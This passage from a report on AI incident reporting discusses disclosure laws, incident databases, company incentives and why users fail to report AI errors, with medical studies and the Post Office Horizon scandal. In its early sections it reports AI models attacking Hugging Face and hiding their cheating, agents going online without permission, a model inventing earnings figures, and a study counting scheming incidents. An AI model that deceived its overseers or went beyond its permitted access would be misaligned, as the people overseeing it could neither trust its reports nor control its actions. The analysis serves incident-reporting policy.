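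| What the public sees | A yearly summary from 2027, without names | No routine publication |

The Hugging Face attack probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. If so, OpenAI had to report it by 25 July, five days after it realised its models were involved. Reports go to the authorities, not the public (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*), so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI met the deadline.

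It is much less clear that the attack met SB 53's definition. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The models tried to hide some of their cheating, but the state would have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The German wiki and most of the six cases from September probably fall outside both laws. Legislators have focused on harm and left out nearly all near misses, which hospitals and airlines find very useful.

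Both deadlines also run from when the developer finds out. A company that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that doesn't, so the rule gives developers a slight incentive not to look. The American aviation rule is better because a pilot's 10 days run from when the pilot knew or should have known about the violation. A similar rule for AI developers might have started the reporting period for Hugging Face before 20 July, though a regulator and OpenAI would surely have argued about the date.

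Even the shortest of these deadlines may be too long in an emergency. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that officials might need to know about a dangerous AI system within hours or minutes. Someone would also have to notice the danger that quickly, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

### Shared reports in aviation and AI

NASA puts the reports it receives in a database that anyone can search, so a pilot who reports a confusing runway sign can help pilots at other airlines. American airlines also pool flight data and staff reports in a confidential programme that the FAA set up in 2007, so an airline can see whether others share its problems.

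The nearest equivalents for AI are voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that these rely heavily or entirely on news stories. They therefore capture deaths and strange or upsetting events well, but are likely to miss technical failures that hurt nobody. Entries can take weeks or months to appear. A database built from news stories also lacks the first-hand accounts that NASA receives.

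Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected more than 183,000 posts from the social network X in which people shared records of their conversations with AI systems. They searched these for signs of scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the system's users or developers don't want, and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

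The difference suggests that growing interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. But people may have been using AI agents more, or posting more screenshots of them, so the chance of something going wrong on any one task may not have risen. Screenshots can be faked, and most users of AI never post about it. The method is fast and doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but it would have missed the six cases OpenAI published in September, because those happened inside the company.

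Neither these collections nor NASA's database can show how common a problem is. Aviation's advantage is that reporters have a reason to come forward and experts read what they send. An AI database could copy both, but it would need money, specialist staff and some protection for contributors.

### Do candid companies look worse?

A company that publishes its failures may worry that it will look worse to customers than a rival that publishes nothing. OpenAI got unflattering headlines for its six voluntary reports, although none of the cases had significant consequences. It also got unflattering headlines for hiding the wiki incident. Nolan (2026) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the company had "stayed quiet about it for weeks".

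A self-interested company would therefore weigh the damage from disclosing an incident against the chance of being found out. Suppose it would lose 10 points of reputation by disclosing the incident, and 30 if somebody else revealed it later. Disclosure is the better choice if the chance of exposure is more than one in three. In the Hugging Face case that chance was close to 100 percent, because the victim had the evidence. For a model that hid mistakes in a training run, it might be 5 percent. The expected loss from staying silent is then 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, much less than 10.

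These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where voluntary disclosure is likely to fail. Companies have good reason to admit failures that outsiders would discover anyway, but little reason to publish internal near misses, which would often be more useful to other developers. Exposure is more likely when staff are free to speak, so a company that frightens its staff also reduces the risk that its undisclosed failures will come out.

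OpenAI did publish six internal cases, which this calculation doesn't predict. It may have wanted to inform the public debate, as it says, or to win back trust after the wiki. Financial Express connects the framework with OpenAI's plans to sell shares on the stock market.

We have little direct evidence on whether AI developers suffer for being candid. California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't settle the question, because it concerns attacks on other organisations, and several of those cases came to light through others. A rough comparison is the University of Michigan Health System, which from 2001 told patients about its errors and offered compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) reports that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also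 falling elsewhere in Michigan, and the money rather than the honesty may have satisfied some patients. Still, the results give no sign that admitting errors led to a surge in lawsuits.

The worry about unfair comparisons is more serious. Suppose one developer checks a million test runs and publishes 20 serious incidents, while another checks 10,000 and publishes 2. The first looks ten times worse, but its rate is 20 incidents per million runs and the second's is 200 per million. If regulators required every large developer to publish what it found, how many runs it checked and how it checked them, careful companies would have less reason to fear looking worse than careless ones. This would also require a shared definition of a serious incident.

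### Sharing incidents in confidence

Developers could instead send their near misses to an independent body, which would remove the company's name and warn other developers. The body could also publish totals and general lessons without embarrassing anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such an agreement helps only if companies share odd results while they still seem minor.

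Pooling reports can help reveal a pattern when several companies may each see one strange event and dismiss it. Kroll and colleagues discuss the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted the incidents. The accidents happened at several hospitals, so few people could see the pattern. The AI cases could be similar. OpenAI's staff saw agents going online without permission in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. An early warning from OpenAI might have led them to check their tests sooner.

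But confidentiality would be hard to maintain. An airline is difficult to identify when hundreds of them contribute reports, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and their engineers might easily guess whose model a report describes. A report detailed enough to be useful could also reveal to competitors how a company builds or tests its models.

A developer might also use a confidential pool to hide bad news, by saying that it had reported an incident to the proper body and didn't need to tell anyone else. One way to prevent this is to limit the pool to incidents that stayed inside the company. If a model reaches somebody else's computers, as happened at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, the developer should have to tell the owner at once and the public soon afterwards. Under that rule, the incident in which a model invented earnings figures could have gone into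 the pool, but the German wiki incident could not.

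## Why do people who use AI systems not report their errors?

AI developers depend on users to tell them about failures that appear only in everyday work. Some users miss these failures because they trust the system too much. Others distrust it so much that they stop reading its output, and they see no reason to complain about a tool they don't use.

### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission and omission, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A doctor makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning. In both cases the doctor doesn't realise there is anything to report.

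*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

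| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In one study, even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Someone who has just agreed with a wrong suggestion won't report it as an error.

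These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the drop could come from losing useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study that addresses this problem. When the AI advice was wrong, the 223 health professionals in the study were less accurate than their own baseline without advice. The mammogram experiment also had an unusually high error rate. A hospital would probably not keep using a product for long if 30 percent of its suggestions were wrong. Users of a better product would see fewer errors, but they might also be less alert to them.

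Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If software makes its output slow to check, users will probably find fewer errors, and the developer may take the lack of complaints as a sign of quality.

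The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Several of the nine hired people online for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. People who are paid by the task have little reason to check carefully. But the radiologists rating mammograms were experts on a familiar task and still followed bad advice, so expertise offers only partial protection.

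*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that also gives some reassurance. Researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors whose consultations had involved a chatbot from those of doctors who had worked without it, and did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's conclusions, but the notes might have looked just as similar if the doctors had ignored it.

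### Trusting the system too little

Ignoring or working around a system because one distrusts it is called disuse. False alarms often cause it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026) surveyed Swiss doctors about electronic medical records (EMRs). One doctor described a system that missed duplicate prescriptions but warned about prescriptions that weren't duplicates. A busy doctor who sees enough of these false warnings may start dismissing all warnings, including the occasional correct one.

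People can also turn against a system that is better than the alternative. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, including some that were wrong. These participants were less likely to choose the algorithm over a human forecaster than those who hadn't watched it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

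*Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies based on interviews and group discussions with 238 clinicians in six countries. Many of the clinicians hoped that AI would take over some of their routine work, but they also worried about its errors, bias and who would be legally liable.

People who distrust an AI tool may ignore it rather than report its errors, although distrust could also prompt them to complain. Ignoring the tool takes no effort, whereas a report takes several minutes and may achieve nothing. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical emergency department with software that is supposed to help decide which patients to see first. The doctors find it useless and stop looking at it. They don't report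 a malfunction, because nothing has broken, so the manufacturer has nothing to pass on to the regulator.

This example is hypothetical, and there is less evidence on disuse than on automation bias. It is plausible that people who abandon a tool rarely report its faults, but Dietvorst's experiments measured which forecaster people chose, not whether they would report the algorithm's mistakes.

The same person can accept an AI system's work unchecked on one task and refuse to use it for another. A lawyer might accept a chatbot's summary of a contract without reading the original, yet refuse to use the chatbot for legal research after it invented a court case.

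### How 100 errors become six reports

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, and half of them appear in front of users who trust it and half in front of users who don't. The trusting users read everything but rarely question it, so they notice only 10 of their 50 errors. They report 5 of these. The distrustful users look at only 10 of their 50 wrong answers. They recognise all 10 as wrong, but only one person bothers to report it. (All these numbers are invented.)

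| | Trusting users | Distrustful users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the system made | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors that users noticed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Errors that users reported | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If the system gave 2,000 answers, its true error rate was 5 percent. A developer who assumed that users report every error would calculate a rate of 0.3 percent and might conclude that the system was very reliable.

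The two groups suffer different kinds of harm. The 40 errors that trusting users miss end up in their work, where they may hurt a patient or lose a court case. The 40 wrong answers that distrustful users never read do no direct damage, but these users also miss correct answers. If they received 1,000 of the 2,000 answers and read a fifth of those, they ignored about 760 correct ones.

A campaign to make the distrustful users more trusting could give the developer a false impression of progress. If these users began to behave like the other group, reports would rise from 6 to 10, but the number of errors that end up in people's work would double from 40 to 80.

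In this example, a better reporting form could more than triple the number of reports, from 6 to 20, if it led users to report every error they noticed. The developer would still not learn about the 80 errors that users missed. To find those, users would have to check more of the answers, or someone would have to look for errors without waiting for a report.

### What people do with the errors they notice

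The survey by Schwappach and colleagues gives an idea of how often people report computer problems at work, although most of the problems it covers have nothing to do with AI. In December 2024 they invited 20,245 Swiss doctors to take part, and 1,933 completed the survey. Of these, 398 said that in the previous four weeks they had experienced an incident with their record system that they thought put a patient at risk. (This is 21 percent of those who took part. The paper gives 23.9 percent, perhaps because some doctors skipped the question.)

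| Whom the 398 doctors told | Share |
|---|---|
| Colleagues | 41.0% |
| Supervisors | 34.7% |
| The incident reporting system | 32.2% |
| The IT department or the supplier | 25.6% |
| Nobody | 17.6% |

Doctors could choose more than one answer, but half used neither of the formal channels, the reporting system and IT, so many incidents were only discussed on the ward. Because the survey had a low response rate, doctors with bad experiences may be over-represented, which would affect the number of incidents more than the pattern of who heard about them.

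How often doctors reported a problem depended heavily on its type. They formally reported about 70 percent of crashes and other reliability problems, but 37 percent of patient mix-ups, such as ordering a scan for the wrong person, and 30 percent of problems with confusing screens. One possible reason is that doctors blame the computer for a crash but blame themselves for opening the wrong record. Most AI mistakes are more like opening the wrong record, because the system appears to work normally and the user decided to rely on it.

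Some doctors had tried to report problems and given up. One wrote that a "culture of silence" at the hospital prevented criticism of the record system. Another had reported problems through the incident reporting system and to technical support, but saw no response or improvement. Schwappach and colleagues add that some suppliers' contracts contain "gag clauses", which restrict clinicians from sharing screenshots of a safety problem.

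As a result, official statistics may greatly understate the harm that computers contribute to. Failures of health IT probably account for only about 0.019 percent of the incidents reported in England and Wales, or 1 report in 5,000. Schwappach and colleagues give the share over 12 years as 0.00019 percent, which can't be right. They cite a 2019 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, whose title refers to 2,627 such incidents over 10 years. If 2,627 were 0.00019 percent of all reports, the total would be about 1.4 billion, or more than 20 for every person living in England and Wales. Most likely, someone mistook the fraction 0.00019 for a percentage. At 0.019 percent, the total would be a more believable 14 million. Even this corrected share is very low for a kind of problem that a fifth of the Swiss doctors had met within a month. Many staff probably file such incidents under another heading,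 such as medication errors.

Radiologists are among the doctors with the most experience of AI. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 of them in Europe and the United States in 2024. Several said it was difficult to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently, because it was extra work and they had no incentive to do it. This was true even when the software had a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. One said, "some people feel motivated to do that, some don't have time for it." Another pointed out that AI is supposed to save radiologists work, so asking them to click a button for every image defeats the purpose.

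A third radiologist objected that the button gives a biased picture, because people tend to click it when the AI is wrong and not when the AI is right. A developer could still learn from those errors but couldn't work out an error rate from the clicks.

This is a small group of 16 people, chosen for their interest in AI. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. Ten of the participants were not yet monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. But if enthusiasts find it hard to record errors, less interested colleagues are unlikely to record them more often.

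*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 109 people, including doctors, nurses, managers, lawyers and IT staff, at one university's network of hospitals, clinics and departments in Romania between February and May 2026. Of these, 39 percent had witnessed an AI error or near miss. Nurses were the least confident that they could explain, document and report an AI error, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Legal and compliance staff were the most confident, at 3.8, but they are much less likely to be at the bedside when an error happens.

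People who knew more about the rules on AI errors tended to feel more confident about reporting them, even within the same profession. Training might therefore help, but confident people may also be more inclined to learn the rules. Staff who had witnessed an error were more confident than those who hadn't (3.4 against 2.9), but they were also more inclined to change how they worked to protect themselves from legal trouble. Popa and colleagues did not ask whether the witnesses had reported anything, and a nurse who feels able to report an error may still be too busy to do it.

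Few reports on medical AI have reached the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Babic and colleagues searched its database for reports on 823 medical devices with AI functions and found 943 between 2010 and 2023, little more than one per device. A blood sugar monitor and a machine that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of them. (The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of the reports, but in its table the four largest product types make up only 82 percent.) The manufacturers of these two products may simply be more careful about reporting, so the products are not necessarily the worst.

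Many of the reports would be of little use to an investigator. None of the reports recorded where the event happened, about a third lacked a date, and 73 percent did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. The database contained two reports of deaths, but both indicated that the device was not to blame.

There is even less evidence outside medicine. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,256 incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected by November 2025, mainly from news stories. With the help of a language model, it classified 286 of them as having happened at work. That is very few for 12 years across every industry, but routine errors at work rarely make the news.

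### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In Britain, hundreds of people who ran post offices suffered terribly because nobody believed that a computer was wrong. The system, Horizon, was ordinary accounting software from the technology company Fujitsu, not AI. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it to record sales and payments. If a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible and demanded the missing money.

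Faults in Horizon created some of these shortfalls, and many sub-postmasters reported them. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, has said that she rang the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000, followed its instructions, and watched the sum double on her screen. Lee Castleton rang the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won, and he went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay legal costs of £321,000. Alan Bates, who had a branch in north Wales, kept reporting problems and refused to pay for losses he couldn't explain. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003.

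Many callers heard that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, so each thought they were alone. The software gave them no way to record on screen that they disputed a figure. Some paid with their savings or borrowed from relatives. Others, including Hamilton, signed accounts they knew didn't balance, which allowed prosecutors to charge them with false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of these cases.

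The law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster could challenge Horizon in theory, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of its known faults. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

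Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that overturned hundreds more. Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led a public inquiry and published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and records that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. He left the question of how the scandal happened for later. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform the presumption about computers.

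Some of this could happen with AI. The person who reports an error may have to pay for it, so an employer who automatically blames the user will discourage reports. When each user deals separately with a helpline, nobody outside can see that hundreds of people have the same problem. If only the supplier can examine the system's records, a user can't prove that the system was at fault.

But sub-postmasters could notice errors more easily than most users of AI can. Someone who saw a shortfall on the screen and had counted the cash twice knew that something was wrong, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may look exactly like a right one. The presumption that computers work correctly also makes even less sense for a language model than it did for Horizon. Language models sometimes invent facts without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, so showing that one was working normally does little to establish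 that a particular answer was true.

### Why AI errors are harder to report

A user may not be able to show anyone the error. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer an hour later, and the supplier may also have changed the model. Suppose a nurse tells the IT department that a chatbot recommended ten times the right dose, but a technician asks it the same question and gets the right dose. Without a copy of the original answer, he may well conclude that she misread it.

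People also don't agree on what counts as an error. One radiologist whom Chow and colleagues interviewed wanted "AI adverse event" defined before anyone set up a system for reporting such events. Babic and colleagues explain why defining one is difficult with the example of a device that gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because it left a 20 percent chance of no disease. But if it gives the same 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is badly wrong, and a doctor who saw only one or two of those patients couldn't have known. Individual reports can't reveal this kind of error, however willing people are to file them.

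To report an error, some users would have to admit that they used AI. If a lawyer pasted a client's contract into a public chatbot against her firm's rules, reporting the chatbot's mistakes would reveal that she broke them. Even where AI is allowed, she may not want her boss to know how much of her work it does. An employer could borrow an idea from American aviation and promise not to punish inadvertent misuse of AI if the user reports it promptly. The promise would not cover someone who broke the rules on purpose, so a firm with strict rules that employees routinely ignore might do better to relax them.

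It may also be unclear who should act. The radiologists generally thought that hospitals and suppliers shared responsibility for monitoring AI, and several thought hospitals had most of it because of their duty to patients. One objected to letting suppliers "mark their own homework". Sharing responsibility is reasonable, but users can then assume that the IT department is monitoring the system, while the IT department assumes that the supplier is.

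The law doesn't settle who is responsible either. The European Union considered a directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and claim compensation for harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Popa and colleagues write that professionals remain uncertain about how far they can reasonably rely on AI and who is responsible if it contributes to harm. A doctor who fears being held liable for following bad AI advice has a reason to leave that advice out of her report.

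### What has been tested

One method researchers have tested to help people notice AI errors is asking them to decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. It would probably have helped the radiologists with the mammograms, because someone who has already written down a rating has to consider why the AI disagrees. But it takes more time, so it makes most sense for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

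Asking the AI to explain itself is less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI even more, though they help when they make the answer easy to check. If an explanation points to a page in the patient's notes, a doctor can check it in seconds, but a fluent paragraph of reasoning may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

There is less evidence on how to get people to report the errors they do notice. In *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, Polisena, Gagliardi and colleagues (2015) looked for research on how hospital staff report problems with medical devices. They found so little that they widened the search to other health technologies, and only two of the 30 studies included were about equipment. The studies suggested electronic forms, more training and feedback. In one of them, the South Australian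 trial, a package of education, easier reporting and better feedback led to more reports. The trial covered incidents of all kinds and took place long before chatbots.

One of the radiologists, who had seen feedback make a difference with AI, told Chow and colleagues that the more feedback people get, the more they are willing to give, and that otherwise "it just fades off". A single interview can't measure the effect, but it is consistent with evidence from the rest of health care that people don't report errors when they think reporting is futile.

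### What is still only a proposal

Schwappach and colleagues propose that doctors should be able to report a problem from inside the record system, with a screenshot and technical details attached. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a button that saves the question, the answer, the time and the model version. This would deal with errors that nobody can reproduce, and users wouldn't have to describe them from memory. But it wouldn't give people a reason to press the button, and the radiologists' experience suggests that many won't.

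Attaching the question can also create a privacy problem, because it may contain a patient's history or a client's secrets. Hospitals already find it hard to agree on what data they can share with AI suppliers, according to one of the radiologists. The report could go first to someone at the hospital, who would remove the patient's details before passing it on. This would be slower, but would give users a named person to report to, which many lack. One radiologist said the AI's supplier had not set up any way to give feedback.

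Some radiology departments already have a local AI lead with time set aside to review doubtful cases, which staff save to a shared folder or report by scanning a code that opens a short form. The lead tells colleagues what is causing the AI's errors and informs the supplier. This seems sensible and fairly cheap, but Chow and colleagues describe it without measuring whether it led to more reports or safer care.

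Audits don't depend on anyone choosing to report. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 10,000 X-rays a year, and a radiologist checks a random 500 of them. If 15 of the 500 are wrong, the hospital can be fairly sure the true error rate is between 2 and 5 percent. An audit like this would have found the errors that both the trusting and the distrustful users missed, in proportion to how common they were. It could still miss a rare but dangerous fault, which is one reason to keep collecting reports.

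The radiologists' most common way of monitoring AI was to compare its output with the radiologist's written report. But if the radiologist saw the AI's suggestion first and wrongly accepted it, her report agrees with the AI and the mistake counts as a success. The mammogram experiment suggests that this could happen often. To avoid it, someone should read the sample without seeing the AI's output. At five minutes an image, 500 images would take about 42 hours a year. Most hospitals could spare that time, although several of the radiologists said they got no time for this work at all.

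Drug safety offers a more ambitious model. Trials of a new medicine rarely involve more than 3,000 people, so they can easily miss a side effect that harms 1 patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after the medicine goes on sale, and look for patterns. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI in health care. Anyone who deals with an AI system, including patients, could report a suspected problem. The report would record the version of the system, the equipment that supplied its data, the events that led to the error and the conditions in which people were working.

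Investigators would then try to find the cause. When doctors suspect a drug, they sometimes stop it to see if the symptom goes away, and may give it again to see if the symptom returns. Balendran and colleagues suggest repeating an AI error under different conditions and testing each part of the system separately. If a scanner had started to produce darker images, for example, investigators might find that the AI works well on images from other scanners. Without such tests, the hospital might just switch the AI off, and other hospitals with the same scanner would learn nothing. A chatbot would be harder to test because its answers vary randomly, so investigators might have to ask the same question hundreds of times to learn how often it goes wrong.

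A scheme like this would still depend on people filing reports. Most of the Ethiopian surveys that Eshetie and colleagues combined were about drug reactions, and on average fewer than half of health workers said they reported them. A drug has a clear name and dose and doesn't change after a patient takes it home, whereas a supplier may update an AI system every few weeks.

Babic and colleagues doubt that reports about individual patients can reveal some of the most important problems with AI, such as poor performance in a group of patients that was missing from its training data. They suggest that manufacturers should also send the FDA an update every three months, describing major changes to a device's training data and to where hospitals use it. Regulators would have to check the updates for accuracy, because manufacturers have an interest in describing their products favourably. The updates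 would be more useful if they also stated how many times people had used each device, so that regulators could calculate the rate of reported problems per use.
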